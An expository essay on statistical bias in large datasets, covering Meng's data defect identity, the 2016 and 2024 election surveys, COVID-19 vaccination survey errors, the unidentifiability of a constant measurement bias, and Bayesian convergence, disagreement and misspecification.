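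Whichever explanation is right, more searches would not have helped, and without the CDC's reports nobody could have measured the error. A simple projection from three-week-old CDC data predicted current flu levels better than Google Flu Trends did. In the researchers' comparison, Google Flu Trends had a mean absolute error of 0.486, against 0.311 for a model based on past CDC figures and the time of year. A model that combined both sources had an error of 0.232. One of its inputs was the recent error of Google Flu Trends, so it could correct for the drift as it went along.

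## Systematic bias: a precise estimate of the wrong value

Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high almost every week for two years. Drift probably caused much of that error, but estimates can be just as persistently too high or too low without drift.

### Measurement bias and selection bias

Systematic bias gets into data in two main ways. In measurement bias, the recorded values tend to differ from the true ones in the same direction, as when a thermometer reads too high or people in a survey report drinking less than they do. In selection bias, the recorded values may all be correct, but a case's chance of getting into the data is related to its value. Suppose a researcher tries to find out how many adults have jobs by calling people at home on weekday mornings. Everyone who answers may tell the truth, but people without jobs are more likely to pick up.

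Covering more of the population can remove selection bias but not measurement bias. If the researcher keeps calling until every adult has answered, the selection bias is gone. But a thermometer that reads too high will still read too high even if someone uses it to measure every tank in the country.

Random error can also make a sample unrepresentative. Ten people picked by lottery may all happen to have jobs. Unlike selection bias, this error averages out to zero if the whole procedure is repeated many times. Repeating the morning phone calls would keep producing samples that include too few people with jobs.

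Statistical bias doesn't require any attitude or intention, unlike bias in everyday speech, which usually means prejudice. The researcher on the phone may be scrupulously fair and still collect biased data, and a prejudiced person can read an accurate scale correctly.

### Bias squared plus variance

When a tank's temperature $\theta$ doesn't drift, the error of the average reading, $\bar X_n - \theta$, is just $\bar e_n + b$, the average random error plus the bias. For independent readings, the random part has an expected value of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Squaring the sum gives the square of the random part, the square of $b$, and twice their product. The product has an expected value of zero, because $b$ is a constant and the random part averages out. This leaves

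$$E\big[(\bar X_n - \theta)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The left-hand side is the mean squared error.

If a thermometer reads 0.2 degrees high and its noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, the standard error after 25 readings is $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$ degrees, the same size as the bias. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, but the average tends to be one standard error too high. The interval therefore contains the true temperature only if the random error falls between −2.96 and +0.96 standard errors. The probability of that is 83 percent if the noise follows a bell curve.

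| Readings | Standard error | Typical total error | Chance that the 95% interval contains the truth | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 83% | 12.5 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 48% | 20 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 2% | 23.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.20 | practically zero | 24.9 |

The typical total error is the square root of the mean squared error. The effective sample size is the number of readings from an accurate but equally noisy thermometer that would give the same mean squared error. It cannot exceed $\sigma^2/b^2$, which is 25 here, so ten thousand readings from the biased thermometer have an effective sample size slightly below 25.

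As readings are added, the estimate's typical error falls from 0.28 to 0.20 degrees and then hardly changes. The interval, however, becomes less reliable, because the formula for its width includes only random error. With few readings, the interval is wide enough to contain the true temperature most of the time despite the bias, but with ten thousand it is a narrow band around the wrong temperature.

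### Meng's identity

A thermometer's bias is the same whether someone takes ten readings or ten thousand. Selection bias depends on who is missing, so its size may change as the data cover more of the population. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for selection bias.

Consider a population of $N$ people, where person $j$ has the value $G_j$. This might be 1 for people who support a certain candidate and 0 for everyone else. Let $R_j$ be 1 if the data include person $j$ and 0 if they don't. The data include $n$ people, a fraction $f = n/N$ of the population. Write $E$ for an average over the whole population. The sample average is the sum of the recorded values divided by the number of people in the data, and dividing both of these by $N$ gives

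$$\bar G_n = \frac{\sum R_j G_j}{\sum R_j} = \frac{E(RG)}{E(R)}.$$

Now subtract the population average, $\bar G_N = E(G)$:

$$\bar G_n - \bar G_N = \frac{E(RG) - E(R)E(G)}{E(R)} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R, G)}{f}.$$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Because $R$ equals 1 for a fraction $f$ of people and 0 for the rest, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Substituting this gives the identity:

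$$\bar G_n - \bar G_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_G.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between whether the data include a person and that person's value. Meng calls it the data defect correlation and treats it as a measure of data quality. The middle term depends only on the quantity of data, and $\sigma_G$ is the spread of values in the population.

For example, suppose five people in a village of ten support a new road. A survey reaches three of the supporters and two of the others, so it puts support at 60 percent, which is 10 points too high. Half the village responded, so the quantity term is 1. The spread is 0.5, and the correlation is 0.2. Multiplying the three gives 0.1, which matches the survey's error.

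The identity is pure algebra and requires no assumptions about probability. It requires the recorded values to be correct, so it covers selection bias but not measurement bias.

In a simple random sample, every possible group of $n$ people has the same chance of being chosen. The correlation is then zero on average and differs from zero in a particular sample only by chance. The expected value of $\rho^2$ is $1/(N-1)$, which follows from comparing the identity with the standard variance formula for such a sample, so $\rho$ is typically about $1/\sqrt N$ in magnitude. For the 232 million eligible voters in the United States in 2016, that is about 0.00007. When people decide for themselves whether to respond, the correlation can be larger.

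Dividing the actual error by the standard error of a random sample of the same size gives

$$\frac{\bar G_n - \bar G_N}{\text{standard error}} = \rho\sqrt{N-1}.$$

If the correlation stays at a nonzero value, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size therefore grows with the square root of the population. Meng calls this the law of large populations. Suppose one country has a hundred times as many people as another, and 1 percent of people in each respond to a survey, with the same correlation. By the identity, both surveys are off by the same number of percentage points. But the larger country has a hundred times as many respondents, and a random sample of that size would have a tenth of the standard error. The larger country's survey error is thus ten times as large relative to the error of a random sample of the same size.

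The quantity term in the identity falls as $f$ rises, but this guarantees a smaller error only if the correlation stays fixed. Suppose a candidate has half the vote, and 0.95 percent of the candidate's supporters respond to a survey, compared with 1.05 percent of everyone else. Supporters then make up 47.5 percent of the sample. If both response rates double, the sample doubles, but supporters still make up 47.5 percent of it. The correlation has changed from −0.0050 to −0.0071, which exactly offsets the gain in quantity.

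The same point applies to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), which extends the argument to the image collections that researchers use to test computer vision. It concludes that collecting more images won't help, because a billion and a trillion are both tiny fractions of all the images in question. This is true if the new images come through the same channels as the old ones, so that whatever the collection overrepresents stays overrepresented. But the tiny fraction alone doesn't establish it, because with a fixed correlation, a thousand times as many images would cut the error by a factor of about 30.

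### The 2016 US election

Meng used the 2016 presidential election to show that even a correlation of 0.005 is not negligible. Survey responses alone aren't enough to calculate the correlation, because they include nobody who failed to respond. Once the election result provides the true vote share, $\rho$ is the only unknown term in the identity.

Meng did this calculation for a large online survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, using the 35,829 respondents whom official records confirmed as voters. The correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was negative in almost every state, and the state values centred close to −0.005, apparently because Trump's voters were less likely to respond. The correlations for supporting Hillary Clinton centred on zero.

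Meng then imagined pooling all the polls conducted before the election. By a very rough guess, these might have added up to 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million responses. With $f = 0.01$, the quantity term is $\sqrt{0.99/0.01} \approx 9.95$, and in a close race $\sigma_G$ is about 0.5. The error is

$$-0.005 \times 9.95 \times 0.5 \approx -0.025,$$

so the pooled polls would put Trump's share about 2.5 points too low. A random sample of $m$ people has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt m$, which equals 0.025 when $m = 400$. In general, when the random error is negligible, the effective sample size is about

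$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \cdot \frac{1}{\rho^2},$$

and here that gives $0.0101 \times 40{,}000$, or about 400 again. In terms of accuracy, 99.98 percent of the responses are wasted. Someone who took the 2.3 million responses for a random sample would report a 95 percent interval of about 0.06 points either side of the estimate, while the truth lay 2.5 points away. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

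The gap in response rates behind all this is the one in the earlier example, 0.95 percent against 1.05 percent.

Meng tested the law of large populations across states. If the correlation is the same in every state, the error relative to a random sample should grow with the square root of the number of voters, giving a slope of 0.5 on logarithmic scales. Without selection bias, the slope should be zero. Meng found a slope of 0.44 for Trump, with a standard error of 0.09, and 0.15 for Clinton, with a standard error of 0.16. The usual 95 percent intervals for Trump's share contained the actual result only in Hawaii, Vermont and Washington DC, all places with few voters.

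The pattern returned eight years later. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied the same method to the 2024 edition of the survey, which had 60,000 respondents. The organisers had chosen them to resemble the adult population in characteristics such as gender and race. Among confirmed voters, the correlation for Trump was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. Chooi also worked out an effective sample size for each state, using all respondents. California had 4,035 respondents, who were worth 13 from a random sample. Wyoming had 88, who were worth 17. Every state came out between 12 and 22, so having 46 times as many respondents bought California nothing. (Some of this error may come from respondents who did not vote, and so has nothing to do with who answered the survey.)

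These numbers are far below 400 because the survey reached fewer than one voter in a thousand and, by the identity, the same correlation produces an error of more than ten points at so small a fraction. This reveals a weakness in the famous figure, because Meng took a correlation from a survey that reached roughly one voter in 4,000 and applied it to an imagined one that reached one in a hundred. If the ratio of response rates carries over instead, the 2.3 million responses would be worth a dozen or two, not 400. However, the calculation leaves out the weighting pollsters use to make up for missing groups. The general lesson holds either way, but the figure of 400 is only illustrative.

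### The vaccination surveys

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with an official count, week by week, during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. The surveys asked American adults whether they had received a first dose. The Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University ran one with Facebook, inviting a random selection of Facebook's active users. The US Census Bureau ran another, the Household Pulse survey, contacting people by email and text message. The polling company Ipsos ran the third, a much smaller survey, with the news site Axios. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none.

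The benchmark was the number of first doses reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Because some reports arrive late, Bradley and colleagues used the CDC's figures as revised by 26 May 2021. They also calculated how the results would change if those figures were still off by 5 or 10 percent.

| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in May 2021 (percentage points) | If the benchmark is off by up to 5% |
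|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 | 14 to 20 |
| Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per round | 4 | 1 to 7 |

A 17-point error is typical of a random sample of about eight people, since the answers had a standard deviation of about 0.49 and $0.49/\sqrt 8 \approx 0.17$. Bradley and colleagues also estimated that a weekly Delphi–Facebook sample had an effective size below 10 in April 2021. The survey's 95 percent intervals were too narrow to see on a graph. The much wider Axios–Ipsos intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

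Both large surveys had already weighted their responses. Delphi–Facebook's weights did not adjust for education or race, and its weighted sample underrepresented adults without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points. These adults were less likely to be vaccinated, which explains part of the survey's error. But the Household Pulse weights adjusted for both education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Political allegiance and rural residence may account for some of the remaining error, though neither survey asked about party.

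In *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) explain the usual corrections as ways to reduce the data defect correlation. Statisticians can weight respondents by the inverse of their estimated chance of taking part, or use the responses to predict everyone else's answers. Both approaches fail if respondents differ from non-respondents in a relevant way that nobody recorded.

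A small sample does not by itself protect against bias. Bradley and colleagues examined three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two of them also missed the benchmark. The Axios–Ipsos survey probably did better because of how Ipsos recruited its panel.

### The reply from the survey's designers

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) responded to an earlier version of the study. They had a stake because they helped design and run the Delphi–Facebook survey, but they agreed that its vaccination figures were too high. They objected to judging the survey by a framework suited only to estimating a population average.

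The survey was meant to detect sudden local rises in symptoms quickly, which is why it needed so many responses. It could also help officials decide which states most needed a vaccination drive. That decision depends on how the states rank, and an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change the ranking. Reinhart and Tibshirani simulated random samples of various sizes to find out how many people it would take to rank the states as well as the survey did. It took nearly 4,000 for 27 March 2021, almost the survey's worst date, and tens of thousands in some weeks. According to the earlier version of the study, a sample of 250,000 contained no more usable information than a random sample of 20, which is too few to include one person from each state.

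They also showed that the correlation can rise when nobody's response behaviour changes. In their example, one half of the population is twice as likely as the other to have had the vaccine and four times as likely to answer the survey. When 20 percent of that half have been vaccinated, the true overall rate is 15 percent and the survey's estimate is 18 percent. When 80 percent of that half have been vaccinated, the true rate is 60 percent and the estimate is 72 percent. The error grows from 3 points to 12 because the gap in vaccination rates between the two halves grows from 10 points to 40, while the imbalance in response stays the same. Bradley and colleagues had found that the correlation increased during the spring, and they acknowledged that this did not necessarily mean response behaviour had changed.

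The most serious objection is that Bradley and colleagues calculated the correlation from the total error, which includes measurement error, but the identity requires the recorded answers to be true. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine a perfect random sample from a population in which half the people are vaccinated, but the interviewer is so intimidating that everyone claims to be. The calculation would give a large correlation even though there is no selection bias. In another example, only vaccinated people respond, but half of them misread the question and give the opposite answer. The survey's estimate of 50 percent is correct, so the calculated correlation is zero despite extreme selection.

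Measurement error may well have mattered in the real surveys. Delphi–Facebook and Household Pulse asked people whether they had been vaccinated. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, with answers including "Yes, I have received the vaccine" and "Yes, someone else", so people embarrassed about being unvaccinated could say yes without lying. Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this as one of many possible explanations, and note that only an experiment comparing the wordings could test it.

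In the published version, Bradley and colleagues accept that their figure includes measurement error and so is not really a correlation, but they maintain that the effective sample size is still valid. They seem to be right for the national vaccination rate, because the effective sample size compares the total error, whatever its cause, with that of a random sample. But the total error doesn't show how much of it came from selection, and the remedy depends on the cause. For example, recruiting a better panel won't fix a question that people are inclined to answer falsely.

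### What a large biased sample can still measure

The same survey programme also ran in India, where its estimates of the vaccination rate were much worse. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) compared them with official Indian figures from May to September 2021. The Facebook survey had about 25,000 responses a week and overestimated the rate by 37 percentage points on average. A telephone survey with about 2,700 responses a week overestimated it by 14. The median effective sample size was 2 for the Facebook survey and 9 for the telephone survey. Even after weighting, 74 percent of the Facebook respondents had been to college, compared with 13 percent of adults in the census.

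The data defect correlation was smaller in India than in the United States, at 0.0040 against 0.0079. Yang and colleagues conclude that selection bias was worse in the United States. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the error, which was three times as large in India. A better explanation for the smaller correlation is that the Indian survey reached a far smaller fraction of the population. As the example of the doubled response rates showed, the same imbalance between groups produces a smaller correlation when fewer people respond. The correlation is therefore a poor way to compare surveys with very different coverage.

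Yang and colleagues also tested how well the survey measured other quantities. For the week-to-week change in the American vaccination rate, the median effective sample size was about 10,000, compared with 15 for the rate itself. In India it was about 1,900, compared with 2. For the gap between American women and men it was about 2,000. The survey estimated that gap at 5 points, while the official figure was 7.

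The reason is that a steady bias cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another. If a thermometer reads 0.2 degrees high in both January and June, then

$$(\theta_2 + b) - (\theta_1 + b) = \theta_2 - \theta_1,$$

and it measures the warming correctly. Only random error is left, so more data helps again.

In practice, the bias is seldom constant. Between early February and mid-May 2021, the American survey's figure rose from about 21 to 77 percent, while the official one rose from about 16 to 62. The survey overstated the increase by about a fifth, as it would in the example of the two halves of the population, where its figure is always 1.2 times the truth. The typical error in a single week's change was only 0.7 points, which is why the effective sample size looks so large. But these small errors tended to be in the same direction and added up to about 10 points in three months. The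 survey was good at showing whether vaccination was speeding up or slowing down, but less good at showing how far it had progressed.

Researchers can also subtract a lasting bias if someone has measured it before. Chooi corrected the 2024 election survey with the average correlation from 2016, which reduced the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote from 13 points to 5. This worked because the bias was similar in both elections, but Chooi warns that it may be different in the next one.

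Large samples are also useful when they cover nearly everyone. Meng arrived at the identity partly by asking whether to trust a survey of 1 percent of the population with a 60 percent response rate, or administrative records that cover 80 percent but are not a random sample. The quantity term is about 13 for the survey and 0.5 for the records, so the records give the smaller error unless their correlation is more than 26 times that of the survey. If the records covered only half the population, that limit would fall to 13 times, and Meng would be less confident in them.

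The assumption of a steady bias can fail badly, as it did in Germany. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared 50 German surveys from 2021 and 2022 with official vaccination records. Seven of the eight surveys that began before July 2021 underestimated vaccination among adults under 60, and 23 of the 26 later ones overestimated it. These were mostly different surveys with different designs, and the official records may contain errors of their own. But subtracting an early survey's figure from a late one's to measure the vaccination campaign's progress would usually have added the two errors together.

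## Whether a learner can detect the error in its own data

Researchers could measure the bias in the vaccination surveys because health officials had counted the doses, and Meng could calculate the bias in the election survey because officials had counted the votes. Most learners have no such count to compare their data with. With enough readings, a learner can detect some errors from the data alone, but it can't detect a constant bias this way.

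### Why a constant bias is invisible

Suppose a learner has a single thermometer in a tank whose temperature, $\theta$, does not change. The argument that the readings cannot reveal the thermometer's bias is short:

1. Each reading is $X_t = \theta + b + e_t$, where $b$ is a constant bias and the noise, $e_t$, has the same probabilities whatever $\theta$ and $b$ are.
2. The probabilities of the readings therefore depend only on the sum $\theta + b$.
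3. So no number of such readings can separate $\theta$ from $b$.

For example, a tank at 20 degrees with a thermometer that reads half a degree too high gives readings around 20.5, and so does a tank at 20.5 degrees with an accurate thermometer. Every record, of any length, has the same probability in both cases, so any method of analysing the record gives each answer with the same probability in both. No answer can be less than a quarter of a degree from both 20 and 20.5, so in at least one of the two cases the method must be off by a quarter of a degree or more at least half the time.

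In statistical terms, the temperature is not identifiable here. A target is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data, so that the values could be distinguished with unlimited data. When a target is not identifiable, no estimate of it is consistent, so replacing the average with a more sophisticated estimate does not help.

### Ways out of the deadlock

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a learner can escape it only where a premise is false.

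A learner can sometimes detect a bias if the noise in its data depends on the quantity it is estimating. Suppose a detector counts radioactive decays, and a fault in its electronics adds exactly 5 to every one-minute total. Decay counts follow the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the true rate is 100 a minute, the recorded totals average 105 but have a variance of 100, because adding a constant doesn't change the variance. A learner who knows this can estimate the true rate from the variance and subtract it from the mean to find the bias. This is slow, since estimating the variance to within about 1 takes some 20,000 totals, compared with 100 for the mean. But if the fault instead produces stray counts at random, averaging 5 a minute, the totals have a mean and variance of 105. The learner can't detect this bias from the totals, because an accurate detector would produce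 the same distribution at a true rate of 105.

In other cases, the learner can change how the target and the bias combine. A carpenter who suspects a spirit level is off can measure a shelf's slope with it, then turn the level round and measure again. Turning the level reverses the sign of the slope $\theta$ but not of the instrument's error $b$, so the readings are $\theta + b$ and $-\theta + b$. If they are 1.5 and −0.5 degrees, half the difference gives a slope of 1 degree, and half the sum gives a bias of 0.5 degrees. Known relations between several targets can also reveal the bias. The angles of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees, so if an instrument reads every angle too high by the same amount, the sum of the three readings exceeds 180 degrees by three times the bias.

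A second thermometer lets the learner work out the first one's bias only if the learner already knows the second one's bias, for instance from testing it in melting ice. If the second has an unknown bias $c$, the two averages settle at $\theta + b$ and $\theta + c$, which differ by $b - c$. A difference of half a degree proves that at least one thermometer is wrong, but the learner can't tell which. If the averages agree, the thermometers may both be right or both be wrong by the same amount.

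A learner may also know a limit on the bias. If the maker guarantees that the thermometer is accurate to within half a degree and the average settles at 20.5, the temperature is between 20 and 21. More readings determine the ends of that range more precisely but do not narrow it.

### A Bayesian learner that allows for bias

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of whatever it doesn't know. As data arrive, it uses Bayes's rule to update the prior into a posterior. The learner can treat the bias as one more unknown. Suppose its priors for the target and the bias are independent bell curves with mean 0, the variance is 1 for the target and 0.04 for the bias, and the noise in a single reading has a variance of 1.

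The average of $n$ readings differs from the target by the bias plus the average noise, which together have a variance of $v_n = 0.04 + 1/n$. When bell curves are combined by Bayes's rule, the reciprocals of their variances add, so

$$\frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}(\theta \mid \text{data})} = 1 + \frac{1}{v_n}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\theta \mid \text{data}) = \frac{v_n}{1 + v_n} \to \frac{0.04}{1.04} \approx 0.0385.$$

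The square root of the limit is about 0.196, so the learner's uncertainty about the target never falls below that standard deviation, however many readings it takes. A learner that assumes zero bias uses $v_n = 1/n$ instead, and its variance, $1/(n+1)$, approaches zero.

Suppose the target is really 1 and the bias 0.3, so that the readings average 1.3.

| Readings | Estimate, allowing for bias | Its standard deviation | Estimate, assuming no bias | Its standard deviation |
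|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.14 | 0.35 | 1.18 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1.24 | 0.22 | 1.29 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.01 |

The two estimates are almost equally wrong. But after ten thousand readings, the learner that allows for bias is 1.3 standard deviations from the truth, which is unremarkable, while the one that assumes no bias is 30 away.

Unlimited readings reduce the standard deviation of the first learner's estimate of the target from 1 to 0.196, but that of its estimate of the bias only from 0.2 to 0.196. Adding thermometers would help more. If each has an independent bias with a variance of 0.04, unlimited readings from four thermometers reduce the standard deviation for the target to 0.10, and from twenty-five to 0.04. But independence is doubtful for thermometers from the same factory.

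### When Bayesian learners converge

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that Bayesian learners converge to the truth under very general conditions. Miller (2018) gives a full proof in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*. Suppose the target is drawn at random from the learner's prior, and the source then produces independent observations whose probabilities depend on the target. If the target is identifiable, the posterior concentrates around the true value with probability one as data accumulate.

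The proof first shows that a Bayesian learner's opinion converges. The learner cannot expect its opinion to move in a particular direction, because it would then have moved already. Sequences with this property are called martingales, and under mild conditions they converge with probability one. The learner's opinion converges to what it would believe given the entire infinite record. The proof then shows that this record determines the target. By the law of large numbers, the frequency of each kind of observation converges to its probability, and if the target is identifiable, only one value of the target fits those probabilities.

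For the biased thermometer, the learner's opinion still settles, but even an infinite record determines only the sum $\theta + b$, so the learner stays uncertain about how much of it is the temperature $\theta$ and how much is the bias $b$.

Even for an identifiable target, the guarantee holds only with probability one according to the prior. Miller notes that a learner who is certain of a single value from the start satisfies the theorem but converges to the truth only if that value is right. Miller replies that this criticism misses the point, because a sensible prior makes the guarantee much stronger. If a finite list of numbers describes the target and the prior has positive density everywhere, the values where convergence fails have zero volume. But the theorem does not identify those values, so it can't establish convergence for any particular one.

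The exceptions can be far more serious when there are infinitely many unknowns. Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) summarises results that the statistician David Freedman proved in the 1960s. For a repeatable process with finitely many outcomes, such as rolling a die, a learner converges to the true probabilities if its prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of them, however small. But with infinitely many possible outcomes, for any two hypotheses there is a prior that gives weight to every neighbourhood of the first and yet leads the learner to become certain of the second when the first is true.

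### Belot's charge of overconfidence

Belot regards the convergence theorems as a liability for anyone who treats Bayesianism as an account of rationality. Suppose a learner sees the digits of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s one at a time, and has to judge whether the sequence eventually repeats the same digit forever. Every finite stretch is compatible with either answer. Call a learner open-minded if, whatever it has seen so far, some further digits would raise its probability for "yes" to at least a half and others would lower it below a half. An adversary who chooses the digits can make such a learner switch between the two answers forever. But by the convergence theorem, the learner gives a total probability of zero to the sequences on which it would fail to reach the truth.

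Belot argues that these sequences are far from negligible by a topological standard, which a game can illustrate. Two players take turns adding as many digits as they like to a sequence. A set of sequences is typical if the second player can always make the result belong to it. The sequences that defeat an open-minded learner are typical in this sense, yet Belot writes that Bayesians are "forbidden to think that there is any chance that they will be fooled".

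This standard is a questionable guide to what a learner should expect, because it reflects what an adversary could arrange, and most data sources are not adversaries. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, gives the example of sequences in which the share of 1s tends to a half. A fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one, but these sequences are topologically atypical, because the second player can repeatedly add enough 1s to push the share above 90 percent. Zaffora Blando also proves that convergence is typical, even in the topological sense, for several natural classes of problem, though every sufficiently complex class contains exceptions.

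In reply, Huttegger (2015) argues in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that the worry mostly disappears for learners who make a large but finite number of observations. Elga (2015) points out in *Bayesian humility* that the charge depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Bayesians who reject that rule can consistently doubt that they will converge.

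Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, object to this kind of modesty. Learners who give up countable additivity, they argue, may have a positive probability of becoming certain of a falsehood, and could not tell this from becoming certain of a truth. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, defend the convergence theorems for learners whose probabilities a computer could calculate. For these learners, the sequences that guarantee convergence are exactly the algorithmically random ones, roughly those without any special pattern that a program could detect.

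This dispute has limited bearing on bias. As Belot acknowledges, Bayesians are not overconfident about problems they know are unidentifiable. Someone who hears only the results of coin tosses can expect to learn how the coin is weighted, but not whether it is a nickel or a dime. Similarly, a learner who allows for bias does not expect to learn what the data cannot identify. Assuming there is no bias makes a learner overconfident, whether or not Belot is right about the theorems.

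### Agreeing about the data but not the target

Critics have long complained that Bayesian learners' conclusions are subjective because the learners may start from different priors. The statistician Leonard Savage answered that shared evidence would bring the learners into agreement about the truth, which is a kind of objectivity (Cisewski et al., 2018, *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*).

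Blackwell and Dubins proved the best-known theorem of this type in 1962, and QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states it plainly. If two learners see the same data and agree about which events have probability zero, both are certain that their forecasts for the entire future of the data will become arbitrarily close.

But people can agree in their forecasts of the data and still disagree about the temperature. Suppose one person is certain that the thermometer is accurate, and another is certain that it reads half a degree too high. After enough readings around 20.5 degrees, their forecasts for the next reading are practically identical. The first still believes the water is at 20.5 degrees and the second believes it is at 20, and more readings won't bring these beliefs closer.

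They could avoid this by being less dogmatic about the thermometer, but slight doubts about what the data mean can also prevent people from agreeing. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study two people who watch the same stream of signals, each marked *a* or *b*, to find out whether the world is in state A or B. In the standard model, both know how often a signal matches the state, say 70 percent of the time. If 70 percent of the signals are *a*, both become certain of A.

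In the researchers' version, neither person is quite sure how reliable the signals are. For example, Ann is 99 percent sure that the signals match the state 69 to 71 percent of the time, and Ben is 99 percent sure that they match it 74 to 76 percent of the time. Each leaves a 1 percent chance that the signals could have any frequency, whatever the state. Ann starts with a probability of one-third for state A and Ben with two-thirds.

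Suppose the share of *a* signals settles at 70 percent. Ann expected exactly this share in state A, so her probability for A rises to 99.96 percent. The share is outside the range Ben considered likely in either state, so he concludes that the signals are uninformative, and his probability for A stays at two-thirds. The gap between them is again one-third and is permanent, although they agree completely about how often *a* will appear in future. If the share had settled at 75 percent, Ben would have become nearly certain and Ann would have learned nothing. Both can foresee this, so each is confident that they will learn the truth and the other won't.

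The gap does not shrink as their doubts do. When Acemoglu and colleagues let the 1 percent, the width of the ranges and the difference between them all approach zero, the final disagreement is still a third. They prove that near every standard model there are models with arbitrarily small doubts that lead to substantial disagreement. But in one standard family of examples, agreement survives if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off as fast as in a bell curve, and breaks down if it falls off slowly. Growing agreement also does not guarantee lasting agreement, because beliefs may move closer together for a long time before they separate.

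Acemoglu and colleagues argue that it can be rational to stop trusting signals that keep pointing the same way. They give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site would be strong evidence, and residue at three would be close to proof. But if the inspectors found it at every site in the country, they would start to suspect their equipment.

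### When every hypothesis is wrong

Doob's theorem assumes that the true source is among the learner's hypotheses. If it is not, the model is misspecified, and the learner can at best find the hypothesis that comes closest. The relevant measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true source gives an outcome $x$ the probability $P^*(x)$ and a hypothesis gives it $P(x)$, the divergence is

$$D(P^* \,\|\, P) = \sum_x P^*(x) \ln \frac{P^*(x)}{P(x)}.$$

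This is the average, per observation, of the logarithm of the true probability minus the logarithm of the probability under the hypothesis. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise.

The measure comes from Bayes's rule, under which the learner multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to each observation. Over many observations, the log odds between two hypotheses therefore change at an average rate equal to the difference between their divergences. However small that difference is, the odds in favour of the closer hypothesis eventually grow without limit.

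Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and the learner allows only two possibilities, that it lands heads 40 percent of the time or 70 percent of the time. The divergences are

$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} \approx 0.020 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.3} \approx 0.087.$$

If the learner starts with even odds, 50 heads in 100 tosses make the odds about 800 to 1 in favour of 40 percent. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds are about $10^{29}$ to 1. The learner would also settle on 40 percent if the true rate were 52 percent, and become certain that the coin favours tails when it favours heads.

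Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. If more than one hypothesis ties for the smallest, the posterior may never settle. For example, if the coin is fair and the learner allows only a 40 or 60 percent chance of heads, the two hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Each head multiplies the odds on 60 percent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, there will typically be about 100 more of one side than of the other, which gives odds of about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1 in favour of one hypothesis. If the tossing goes on long enough, the learner will become just as certain of the other, and it will keep switching forever.

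*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the convergence result to models with infinitely many unknowns, under extra conditions on the prior and the complexity of the model. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) showed that these conditions matter by simulating a learner that fits a curve to points. Half of the points had horizontal positions drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and heights that were pure noise around zero. The other half lay exactly at (0, 0). The best curve was a flat line at zero, which was also the simplest the learner considered. But the learner wrongly assumed that the noise was the same everywhere, and as points accumulated, its posterior moved to more and more complicated curves that predicted badly. The learner did very well when it used only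 the noisy points, so adding the points at (0, 0) made it worse even though they lay exactly on the best curve.

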